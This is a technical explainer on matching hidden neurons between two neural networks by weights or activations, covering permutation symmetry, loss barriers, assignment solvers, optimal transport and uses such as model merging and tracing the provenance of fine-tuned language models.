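# Matching neurons between two neural networks by weights or activations

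## Why neurons can be reordered, and what matching tries to recover

Neuron matching pairs the hidden neurons of one neural network, one to one, with those of another. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, are learned in training. The hidden neurons are those between the input and the output, and their numbering is arbitrary. If you renumber them and move each neuron's weights to its new position, the network's file looks different, but the network computes exactly the same function. The goal of matching is to undo such a renumbering. Researchers also match networks that never shared a numbering, but in that case matching can at best find neurons that play similar roles.

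Researchers first matched neurons to find out whether two networks trained on the same task learn the same things. Matching was later used to merge networks by averaging their weights, which makes sense only if neuron 17 in one network does roughly what neuron 17 does in the other. A more recent use is establishing a model's provenance. Once a company has published the weights of a language model, other people can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and release the result under a new name. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that developers want to detect this to enforce their licences, and that outside auditors want to trace open models because nobody can easily monitor how people use them.

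### The symmetry of a hidden layer

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) shows the symmetry in its plainest form. It is a stack of layers in which every neuron reads all the outputs of the layer before. With $z_1 = x$ for the input, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here row $i$ of the matrix $W_\ell$ contains the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\ell+1}$ contains its outgoing weights. The vector $b_\ell$ contains one bias per neuron, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

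A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by $P$ reorders its coordinates, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ puts them back, so $P^\top P$ is the identity. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the reordering of one hidden layer as three replacements:

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell$$

$$b'_\ell = P b_\ell$$

$$W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

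The rows of the layer move, the biases move with them, and the columns of the next layer follow. What the next layer receives is then the same as before:

$$W_{\ell+1}P^\top \sigma(P W_\ell z_\ell + P b_\ell) = W_{\ell+1}P^\top P\,\sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell) = W_{\ell+1}\,\sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The first equality holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each coordinate separately, so reordering the coordinates before applying $\sigma$ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) stress in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* that more general linear maps lack this property. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) counterclockwise by 90° gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation takes to (0, 1).

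Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has incoming weights (2, −1), bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weights (−1, 4), bias 0 and outgoing weight 1. On the input (1, 1), their activations are 1.5 and 3, so the output is 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 7.5. Reversing the order of the neurons only swaps the two terms in the sum, so the output stays the same.

In a network with several hidden layers, each hidden layer can have its own permutation. The weight matrix $W_\ell$ between two hidden layers then becomes $W'_\ell = P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top$, where $P_\ell$ reorders the rows to match layer $\ell$ and $P_{\ell-1}^\top$ reorders the columns to match layer $\ell-1$. Only the network's inputs and outputs keep their order, since the order of the input pixels and output classes is part of what the network computes.

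A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, and the number of orderings for a whole network is the product of these numbers over its hidden layers. For an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues give about $10^{3498}$ orderings, though computing $(512!)^3$ directly gives closer to $10^{3500}$. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, they give $10^{55109}$. By comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{82}$. There are too many orderings to try one by one, so any practical method has to build the right one from local evidence about which neurons resemble each other.

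Other changes besides permutations also leave a network's function unchanged. In networks with tanh activations, one can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, worked out the group that these flips and permutations form together. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. Attention heads in transformers have further symmetries. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), set rescaling aside, arguing that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, tends towards one balanced scaling but is equally likely to arrive at any ordering. This argument is reasonable for networks straight out of training, but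 it doesn't apply to a copy that someone has deliberately rescaled.

### Why a direct comparison fails

The usual measure of likeness between two neurons is the cosine similarity of their weight vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of their lengths. In the two-neuron example, comparing the original and reordered networks position by position pairs (2, −1) with (−1, 4), which gives −0.65. This is lower than we would expect for two unrelated networks, even though these two compute the same function.

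In wide layers, comparing a network with a shuffled copy position by position typically gives a cosine similarity near zero. A random shuffle leaves on average one neuron in its old place, whether the layer has ten neurons or ten thousand, so nearly every position in a wide layer pairs two unrelated neurons. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in magnitude. Trained weights are not quite random directions, so real similarities can be somewhat further from zero, but a shuffled copy will look about as different from the original as a network trained from scratch.

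If a copy's neurons have only been shuffled, an inspector can detect it by comparing quantities that do not depend on their order. Sorting all the weights of a layer by size, for example, gives the same list before and after the shuffle. The length of the weight vector also stays the same, which is why Chen and colleagues find all the equivalent copies of a network on a single sphere. But a little fine-tuning changes every entry in the sorted list, and after that a close resemblance between summaries proves little, because unrelated networks can have similar summaries too. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights and found that the average activations of their neurons followed almost identical distributions.

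Comparing the incoming weights of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other works in the first hidden layer, because the weight matrix columns correspond to inputs in a known order. It fails in later layers because the columns follow the order of neurons in the previous layer, which can differ between the models. Even a neuron and its exact duplicate can then have the same incoming weights in a different order. Weight matching handles this by solving for each layer's matching while holding those of the neighbouring layers fixed, and repeating until no matching changes.

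### Three recovery problems

An inspector typically has a reference model of known origin and a suspect model that someone says is their own work. Whether a correct matching exists depends on which of three possible relationships the two models have.

Suppose the suspect network is an exact copy whose neurons someone has shuffled with a secret permutation. A correct matching then exists, and the natural score for a proposed matching is its recovery rate, the share of neurons it assigns to their true counterparts. A random guess recovers one neuron on average. Only neurons with identical weights are ambiguous, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Once the inspector applies the right permutation, the two files match exactly, which confirms that the suspect is a copy.

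Matching is harder when somebody has altered the copy as well as shuffled it, whether by fine-tuning, quantizing (rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits) or pruning (deleting some neurons or layers). A true permutation still exists, because each neuron of the suspect descends from a particular neuron of the reference model. But true partners are now only similar, so matching depends on how much of the similarity survives the alteration. A good deal can survive when nobody has shuffled the neurons. The developers of Llemma, a mathematics model, trained Meta's Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget, and Zhu and colleagues could still link the two models from their weights. Crisostomi (2026) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Model Merging*, that pre-training partly fixes the arrangement of neurons, which helps to explain why people can usually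 average fine-tuned versions of one base model without matching them first. Pruning also leaves some neurons of the reference model without a partner. Zhu and colleagues traced the layers of the pruned Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B from which they derive.

Independent models have no true permutation between them. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were drawn separately, even if both trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. No neuron in one descends from any neuron in the other. A matching algorithm still returns a pairing, and some of the pairs may look good. If three networks A, B and C had a common underlying order, then mapping A's neurons to B, on to C and back to A should return each neuron to its original place. Crisostomi reports that separate pairwise matchings from the *Git Re-Basin*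 method did not do this. The network ended up at a distance of about 41 from its original weights, in a different valley of the loss. Part of that could be error, since the algorithm finds only approximate solutions, but it is also what one would expect if there were no underlying order.

The inspector has to be ready for all three because there is no way to tell from the suspect file alone which one applies. A method that only works on exact copies will miss a stolen model that has been briefly fine-tuned. A method tested only on copies, altered or not, has an unknown rate of false accusations. The algorithm picks the best pairing out of a huge number, so matched neurons will look more alike than randomly paired ones even when the models are unrelated. A similarity of 0.3 after matching therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what independent models score, and statistical tests of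 common origin are designed to supply that baseline.

Most derived models in circulation are undisguised. Fine-tuning doesn't change the order of the neurons, so these models can be compared directly with the original. Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture this way, and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. They also say that someone who fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units will probably escape tests that assume the original order. Shuffling takes almost no effort and does not degrade the model, so it is one of the first disguises to plan for.

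### The loss barrier

For independent models there is no recovery rate to compute, so researchers need another way of judging a matching. The common one is to average the two networks and see whether the result still works. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of error that training drives down. Take two models with weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$, and move in a straight line from one to the other. The loss barrier is the height of the highest point on the way, measured from the average loss of the two ends:

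$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big).$$

Entezari and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which subtracts a linear interpolation of the two models' losses from the loss at each point on the path. The definitions agree when both models have the same loss. If one has a loss of 0.2 and the other 0.4, and the loss rises evenly between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 0.1 and theirs gives 0. Their definition seems better for models with unequal losses, since an even rise is not an obstacle.

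A network and its shuffled copy have equal losses, but the barrier between them can be high because the network halfway between them averages neurons with unrelated functions. Undoing the shuffle makes the two networks identical, which removes the barrier. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, Entezari and colleagues compared barriers between networks trained from different random starts with barriers between shuffled versions of a single trained network. The two kinds of barrier behaved similarly. An inspector therefore cannot use the unmatched barrier to distinguish a shuffled copy from an unrelated model.

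A low barrier does not prove copying either. Entezari and colleagues measured barriers between networks trained separately to recognize handwritten digits, an easy task. Without any matching, the barrier was 0.017 for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and 0.885 for ResNet18, a deeper network. Width, depth and the difficulty of the task all affect the barrier, so an inspector would have to compare it with barriers between separately trained networks of similar width and depth, on a similarly difficult task.

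### Choosing the best pairing

Whatever measure of similarity one prefers, the scores for a layer form a square table $S$, with a row for each neuron of the reference model and a column for each neuron of the suspect. The linear assignment problem is to choose one entry in every row and every column so that the total is as high as possible. In matrix form, one looks for the permutation matrix $P$ that maximizes $\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} S_{ij}$. (Some authors minimize a table of costs instead. Reversing the signs turns one version into the other.)

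Matching neurons by repeatedly taking the best pair and crossing out its row and column can miss the best overall matching. A table for three neurons shows how this happens.

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reference 2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reference 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The greedy method first pairs reference 1 with suspect 1, which have the highest score, 0.9. It then pairs reference 3 with suspect 3, the best remaining entry at 0.7. That leaves reference 2 with suspect 2 at 0.2, for a total of 1.8. But reference 1 had a good alternative to suspect 1, and reference 2 did not. Pairing reference 2 with suspect 1 (0.85) and reference 1 with suspect 2 (0.8) lowers reference 1's score by 0.1 and raises reference 2's by 0.65, for a total of 2.35. None of the other four pairings scores above 1.3.

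Another option is to match each reference neuron to the most similar suspect neuron, even if two reference neurons then share a match. Li and colleagues call this a semi-matching and use it alongside one-to-one matching. Here it totals 2.45, with suspect 1 matched twice and suspect 2 left unmatched. The semi-matching total is always at least as high as the one-to-one total, and a large gap between them means that several neurons in one network have the same best match in the other. However, a semi-matching does not yield a permutation, so it cannot undo a shuffle.

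Exact solutions are practical to compute. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, and the later Jonker–Volgenant algorithm both find the optimal pairing of $n$ neurons in a number of steps that grows at worst with $n^3$. Dell'Amico and Toth (2000), in *Algorithms and codes for dense assignment problems*, survey the main approaches and compare eight available programs. For a layer of 512 neurons, $n^3$ is about 134 million, which a computer gets through quickly, while the number of possible orderings is about $10^{1166}$. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, aligned and merged six image classifiers with layers no wider than about 600 neurons. This took about 15 seconds on one graphics processor, using an exact solver with roughly cubic running time. However, a layer of 11,000 neurons can take about ten thousand times as much work as a layer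 of 512.

### How the methods came about

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry of hidden layers in 1990, and for a long time it was mainly treated as a fact about the geometry of training. In 2015, Li and colleagues matched neurons by the correlation of their activations to see which features different networks share. To merge networks, Singh and Jaggi used optimal transport, which lets a neuron correspond to a blend of several others and can compute the alignment from activations or from weights alone. Tatro and colleagues used one-to-one matching to find curved paths of low loss between trained networks. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, with the right permutations, most networks found by SGD would have no loss barrier on the straight line between them. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues introduced three matching algorithms, one of which needs no data,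 and demonstrated the first zero-barrier connection between independently trained ResNets, though only for wide ones. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) narrows the claim by arguing that the earlier evidence supports a suitable permutation for each pair of networks, but not a single permutation per network that fits all the others at once.

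## Activation matching: pairing neurons by their responses to the same inputs

Activation matching runs both models on the same inputs and scores each pair of neurons by how similarly they respond. An assignment solver then uses the table of scores to match the neurons. A neuron and its shuffled copy respond identically wherever they sit in their layers, so the order of neurons in earlier layers doesn't affect the scores, though it spoils a direct comparison of weights. However, the inspector has to choose the inputs (the probe data), and a poor choice can make some neurons impossible to tell apart.

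### From activations to a permutation

Suppose the inspector runs $n$ probe inputs through the reference model A and records one hidden layer. This gives a matrix $Z_A$ with a row for each of the layer's $d$ neurons and a column for each input. Running the same inputs through the suspect model B gives a matrix $Z_B$ with its columns in the same order. In a language model, every token of a text can supply a column. In a convolutional network, every position in an image can supply a column, because the network applies each filter at every position. Li and colleagues counted each filter as one neuron and sampled its values across images and positions.

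The product $Z_A Z_B^\top$ is a $d \times d$ table. Its entry for neuron $i$ of A and neuron $j$ of B is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (Z_A)_{ik}\,(Z_B)_{jk},$$

which is large when both neurons are strongly active on the same inputs. The solver turns this table into a permutation $P_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. After doing this for every hidden layer, the inspector uses the permutations to reorder B's weights and biases to match A's.

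The table for a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 17 million entries, regardless of the number of inputs. One can add up the products batch by batch without storing all the activations.

Ainsworth and colleagues derive this score from least squares regression. Ordinary regression would look for any matrix that maps B's activations onto A's with the smallest squared error. They allow only permutation matrices. Writing $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ for the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ for the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, the error expands to

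$$\lVert Z_A - PZ_B\rVert_F^2 = \lVert Z_A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert PZ_B\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\langle Z_A, PZ_B\rangle_F.$$

The first term does not involve $P$. The second does not depend on $P$ either, because reordering the rows of $Z_B$ leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the last inner product, which is the total score of the pairing:

$$\langle Z_A, PZ_B\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \sum_k (Z_A)_{ik}(Z_B)_{jk} = \langle P,\, Z_AZ_B^\top\rangle_F.$$

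If $P$ could be any matrix, the second term would also vary, and the problem would no longer reduce to a table of pair scores.

Each layer has its own assignment problem. Reordering the neurons in layer 3 of B, along with their outgoing weights, does not change layer 4's activations, so layer 4's score table stays the same. The layers can therefore be matched in any order or all at once, and a mistake in one does not spread to the next. In weight matching, by contrast, each layer's matching depends on those of its neighbours. Crisostomi still states the same assignment problem for activation matching in 2026.

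### Choosing the score

Raw inner products depend on the size of the activations as well as their pattern. The following table gives the activations of two reference neurons and two suspect neurons on four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Reference 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspect 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspect 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

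Reference 1 and suspect 1 both rise by 2 on inputs 1 and 3. Reference 2 and suspect 2 both rise by 2 on inputs 1 and 2. The right pairing is therefore 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. Three common scores give these totals:

| Score | Right pairing | Crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inner product | 48 + 12 = 60 | 88 + 4 = 92 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.77 + 0.95 = 1.72 | 0.89 + 0.50 = 1.39 |
| Centred correlation | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

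The raw score picks the wrong pairing. Reference 1's activation is always around 11, so its score with any suspect neuron is roughly 11 times that neuron's total activation, and suspect 2 has the larger total. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the activation vectors and finds the correct pairing. But reference 1 still scores higher with suspect 2 (0.89) than with its true partner (0.77), because the large constant part of its activation remains. Correlation first subtracts each neuron's mean over the probe inputs, so it compares only how the activations vary across those inputs.

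In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, the most active neurons in a layer had average activations ten to a hundred times those of the least active. One network's horizontal-line detector averaged 121.8, while similar detectors in two of the other networks averaged about 27. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores scale. They also tried mutual information, which picks up nonlinear dependence as well, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

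Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked as well as raw inner products, but kept the inner products because they considered them more principled and easier to implement. They were matching neurons in order to average networks, so it makes some sense for large activations to count for more, since these usually contribute more to the next layer's input. Someone counting how many neurons are matched correctly has no reason to weight them by the size of their activations.

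Correlation is also harder to defeat by tampering. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias multiplies all its activations by a constant, which leaves its correlations unchanged. If a copy has only been shuffled and rescaled, true partners still have a correlation of exactly 1, whereas raw scores may be higher for wrong pairs. Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights turns a correlation of 1 into −1, so the inspector should compare absolute values for tanh networks.

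One can also compare pre-activations, the values that enter the activation function. Singh and Jaggi did this because it generally worked slightly better. This may be because ReLU turns every negative value into zero, which erases differences that could help tell neurons apart.

### How much probe data, and what kind

If one network is an exact copy of the other with its neurons reordered, a single input is enough to match a layer, provided all the layer's neurons have different activations on that input. Sorting the two lists of activations then pairs the neurons perfectly. Centred correlation needs more than two inputs, because with only two every correlation is either 1 or −1.

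In an altered copy, true partners must correlate more strongly than unrelated neurons do by chance. For unrelated neurons and $n$ independent inputs, a measured correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the highest of $d$ such correlations is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d / n}$. For 4,096 neurons this is 0.41 with 100 inputs and 0.04 with 10,000. True partners with a correlation of 0.9 would be easy to find in either case, but with 100 inputs, partners with a correlation of 0.3 would often have a lower correlation than some unrelated neuron. The estimate is too low for real models, because neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent and neurons in the same layer often respond to related things.

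Singh and Jaggi tested how the number of probe inputs affects matching, using two small digit classifiers that were each about 97.7% accurate. They aligned one network to the other, averaged their weights and tested the result. The averaged network was 24.8% accurate with 2 probe inputs, 75.0% with 10, 91.0% with 25 and 95.4% with 100. Using 200 raised accuracy only to 95.8%. Averaging without any alignment gave 73.8%, so matching with only 2 inputs was worse than not matching at all.

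These figures probably overstate how much data a strict matching needs. The experiment used a soft alignment that blends several neurons together, and with 2 inputs it reduced the aligned model's accuracy to 20% before any averaging. A true permutation leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, even if it pairs the wrong neurons.

If the suspect model is an exact copy, the probe inputs do not have to resemble the training data, because the two models respond identically to every input, including random tokens. But the inputs do have to activate enough neurons. Li and colleagues observed that the least active neurons in the second layer of their networks seemed to respond to rare, specific concepts, which random inputs may never contain.

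The effect of random tokens is harder to predict for a fine-tuned copy. They might help by avoiding the subjects on which fine-tuning changed the model most, or hurt because neither model has learned to behave consistently on nonsense. Ordinary text on many subjects seems safer.

Some evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from image models. *PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) merged classifiers fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as clip art and paintings. Using ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, in place of those pictures lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the merged model was the size of one original. When the classifiers had different sets of labels, accuracy fell by up to four points.

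The base models behind these models had learned from ImageNet, however, so it was not really unfamiliar to them. Procedurally generated images are a stricter test. Merging two ImageNet classifiers with generated images came within one point of merging them with real images, but only when the merged model was 20% larger than either original. All these experiments also used the probe data to refit the merged weights, so the results do not isolate the data's effect on matching.

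### Dead, duplicate and rarely active neurons

A dead ReLU neuron, one that outputs zero on every probe input, has a row of zeros in the score table, so every partner scores equally well. Its correlation with any other neuron is zero divided by zero, and the inspector has to replace this undefined value before calling the solver. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead in both models and all the others match correctly. The solver pairs the dead neurons arbitrarily and gets one right on average, so the average recovery rate is 90.1%.

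A test on an unshuffled copy can hide this problem. A solver that breaks ties by position will match every dead neuron to its own copy, so the recovery rate will look perfect. Shuffling the copy before matching prevents this.

Duplicate neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, so they respond identically to every input and no probe data can distinguish them. Their outgoing weights could distinguish them if those differ, but activation matching does not use outgoing weights. Swapping two duplicates does no harm when the networks are averaged, because the next layer receives the same sum either way. However, the swap counts as an error in the recovery rate, and the two weight files still don't match.

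More data helps with neurons that activate rarely but not never. A neuron that is active on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of staying inactive across 1,000 independent inputs, but less than a 1% chance across 50,000. A single activation is still too little to match neurons reliably. If two neurons are each active only on the same single input in the sample, their activations have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond differently to other inputs. Using pre-activations removes many of these ties, because negative pre-activations still vary between inputs while the neuron's output stays at zero.

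### Relaxing the one-to-one rule

One-to-one matching assumes that both layers have the same features and the same number of neurons for each. In one comparison of two networks, Li and colleagues found four neurons for green objects in the first network and three in the second. A one-to-one matching can pair three of the four sensibly but must pair the fourth with an unrelated neuron. Li and colleagues used semi-matching as an alternative, which lets the fourth share a partner with another neuron.

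They also predicted each neuron's activations as a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This worked in the first two layers, where each prediction used an average of 4.7 and 2.5 neurons respectively, but it worked poorly in the next three. They first had to put all neurons on a common scale, because the most active ones would otherwise have dominated the error.

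#### Optimal transport

Singh and Jaggi replaced the permutation with a transport plan. Imagine that each of the $d_A$ neurons in a layer of A holds an equal share of one unit of mass, and that each of the $d_B$ neurons of B must receive an equal share. Moving mass from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ costs $C_{ij}$, the distance between their activation vectors. The plan $T$ is the cheapest way to move everything:

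$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_A}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_B}.$$

When the layers are equally wide, at least one optimal transport plan is a permutation scaled by $1/d_A$. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) attributes this to the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which says that every plan of this kind is a weighted average of such scaled permutations. The average cannot have a lower objective value than the best permutation in it. When the objective uses squared distances, the result is ordinary activation matching.

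When the two networks have different widths, the matching has to mix neurons. Suppose A has three neurons and B has two. Each neuron of A supplies a third of the mass and each neuron of B receives half, so one possible plan matches B's first neuron to two parts of A's first neuron and one part of A's second. Aligning A to B then replaces A's neurons with weighted averages like this one.

One can also soften the plan on purpose by adding a regularization term, which makes the plan faster to compute. In *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023), a single parameter controls the softness, with lower values giving harder alignments. In Singh and Jaggi's digit experiment with 200 probe inputs, the softened alignment lowered the aligned model's own accuracy from 97.7% to 97.0%. An exact solver left that accuracy unchanged and produced a more accurate averaged model, at 96.2% compared with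 95.8%.

Optimal transport can align a pruned model with its original. In one test, Singh and Jaggi removed 90% of the filters in one layer of an image classifier, and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 81.5%. Aligning the two networks by weights and averaging the original into the pruned one restored accuracy to 89.4%. The equal-mass rule is a poor fit for tracing origins, though, because each surviving neuron descends from exactly one original neuron, yet the plan must also match the deleted neurons to surviving ones. A rectangular assignment problem, which gives every suspect neuron one partner and leaves the surplus reference neurons unmatched, describes pruning better.

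Pruning can also remove whole layers, so the inspector does not know which layers to compare. The 2025 paper on multi-level transport addresses this kind of problem by computing a neuron-level plan for every pair of layers, with correlation distance as the cost, and then using the resulting costs to decide how the layers correspond.

#### Partial matching

PLeaS, a method by Nasery and colleagues, starts with ordinary activation matching and ranks the matched pairs in each layer by the distance between their activations. It merges only the $k$ closest pairs and keeps the other neurons separate, so a layer of width $d$ grows to $2d - k$. With 512 neurons and 400 merged pairs, the new layer has 624 neurons. A second step fits the merged weights by least squares to make each layer reproduce the combined activations of the two originals.

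The second step accounts for much of the method's success, but one comparison leaves it out. The researchers permuted and averaged two classifiers, one for clip art and one for paintings, that had started from different random weights. When the merged model was the size of a single model, it was about 15% accurate on both kinds of picture. When it was allowed to be 20% larger, so that the worst pairs could stay separate, it reached 51% on clip art and 46% on paintings. A minority of bad pairs had evidently caused most of the loss in accuracy. Anyone inspecting a matching can therefore look at the score of each pair, since a matching that is poor on average may contain many very good pairs.

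### Learning to align

*Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network called Deep-Align to do the matching. Deep-Align takes the weights of two models and produces a list of features for each neuron. It then passes a table of the cosine similarities between these features to an assignment solver. Its design guarantees that shuffling a model's neurons shuffles their features in the same way. The researchers made labelled examples with little effort by shuffling a trained model with a known permutation and adding noise. They also trained Deep-Align on pairs of separately trained models, rewarding permutations that brought the two models' weights close together and kept the loss low between them.

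"Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment" proves that its alignment network, Deep-Align, can reproduce activation matching. For any fixed set of probe inputs, some setting of Deep-Align's parameters approximates both models' activations closely enough to return the same permutation. In effect, Deep-Align could learn its own probe data. The proof requires the best pairing to beat every other by some fixed margin. Randomly drawn tables of pairing scores almost always have such a margin, but two dead ReLU neurons in the same layer produce an exact tie, and the guarantee no longer applies.

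According to a second theorem, Deep-Align recovers the permutation of an exactly shuffled copy for almost every choice of its own parameters, including untrained ones. True partners get identical features and a similarity of 1, and all other pairs almost always score lower. The theorem does not cover fine-tuned copies.

Navon and colleagues compared the methods by loss barrier on independent models. For small convolutional classifiers, activation matching lowered the barrier from 1.12 to 0.23, and Deep-Align did equally well. For VGG16, a deeper classifier, activation matching raised the barrier from 1.13 to 2.33, while Deep-Align lowered it to 0.67. Activation matching made the activations more similar in both cases, so a better matching score does not guarantee a better averaged network.

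Even when neurons are paired correctly, a barrier may remain because averaging their activations reduces the variance. If two matched neurons vary equally but have a correlation of only 0.4, the standard deviation of their average is about 84% of either neuron's, and the loss can build up from layer to layer. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, credits Jordan and colleagues with identifying this problem. Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales the merged network's activations to restore their usual mean and spread, and it reduced barriers by 60 to 100%.

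Deep-Align is fast once trained, but it would be hard to train for language models. Each version works for only one architecture, and the researchers used 4,500 trained networks for each of their convolutional architectures, the largest of which had 15 million weights. On the small classifiers, about 100 training networks were enough for it to do as well as a slower optimization method, but even 100 is far more than the number of separately trained models that usually exist for one large language model architecture.

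## Weight matching: solving for all layers together without data

Weight matching compares the weights of the two models directly, so it needs no probe data and no collection of trained networks to learn from. But the layers can't be solved separately, because a neuron's weights connect it to neurons in neighbouring layers, whose order is also unknown.

### The objective

Let A be the reference model and B the suspect, each with $L$ weight matrices. A matching $\pi$ consists of one permutation for each hidden layer, $P_1, \dots, P_{L-1}$. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the matching that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

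$$\min_\pi \lVert \Theta_A - \pi(\Theta_B)\rVert^2.$$

Reordering B's weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. As with activations, minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing an inner product, which splits into one term per weight matrix:

$$\langle W_1^A, P_1W_1^B\rangle_F + \langle W_2^A, P_2W_2^BP_1^\top\rangle_F + \dots + \langle W_L^A, W_L^BP_{L-1}^\top\rangle_F.$$

The first term has no permutation on the right and the last has none on the left, because the network's inputs and outputs keep their order. Biases add a term $\langle b_\ell^A, P_\ell b_\ell^B\rangle$ for each hidden layer. A convolutional layer has one weight matrix for each position in its filters, and the same permutations apply to all of these matrices.

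Some architectures restrict which permutations a matching can use. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that group normalization, which rescales neurons in groups, assigns neurons to groups by position. Moving a neuron to another group changes what the network computes, so a matching would have to keep the groups together.

As with raw activation scores, large values count for more than small ones, so rescaling a copy's ReLU neurons changes the scores.

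### Why the joint problem is hard

With one hidden layer, the objective has two terms and each contains $P_1$ once. The total is a sum of pair scores, and a single linear assignment problem gives the exact answer. With two hidden layers, the middle term contains two unknown permutations. If $p_\ell(i)$ is the neuron of B that $P_\ell$ pairs with neuron $i$ of A, this term is

$$\langle W_2^A, P_2W_2^BP_1^\top\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j} (W_2^A)_{ij}\,(W_2^B)_{p_2(i),\,p_1(j)}.$$

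How well two neurons in layer 2 match now depends on how the neurons in layer 1 are paired, and vice versa, so there is no fixed table of scores to give to an assignment solver.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so an efficient algorithm for every case would also solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann studied in 1957. An example is placing $d$ factories on $d$ sites, where $C$ records the traffic between factories and $D$ records the distances between sites. The cost of a placement is $\langle PCP^\top, D\rangle_F$. The same permutation $P$ appears on both sides of $C$ because each factory sends and receives goods at its site.

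Weight matching has two separate permutations, $P$ and $Q$, so the proof has to force them to be equal. It does this by adding a large number $\lambda$ to the diagonals of the matrices. For the maximization version,

$$\langle P(C+\lambda I)Q^\top, D+\lambda I\rangle_F = \langle PCQ^\top, D\rangle_F + \lambda\langle PCQ^\top, I\rangle_F + \lambda\langle PQ^\top, D\rangle_F + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ^\top).$$

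The trace in the last term counts the positions where $P$ and $Q$ agree. It equals $d$ when they are identical and is smaller otherwise. If $\lambda$ is more than $5d$ times the largest entry of $C$ and $D$ in absolute value, the other terms cannot make up for any disagreement, so the best solution has $P = Q$. The two terms with a single $\lambda$ then become constants, and only the quadratic assignment problem remains.

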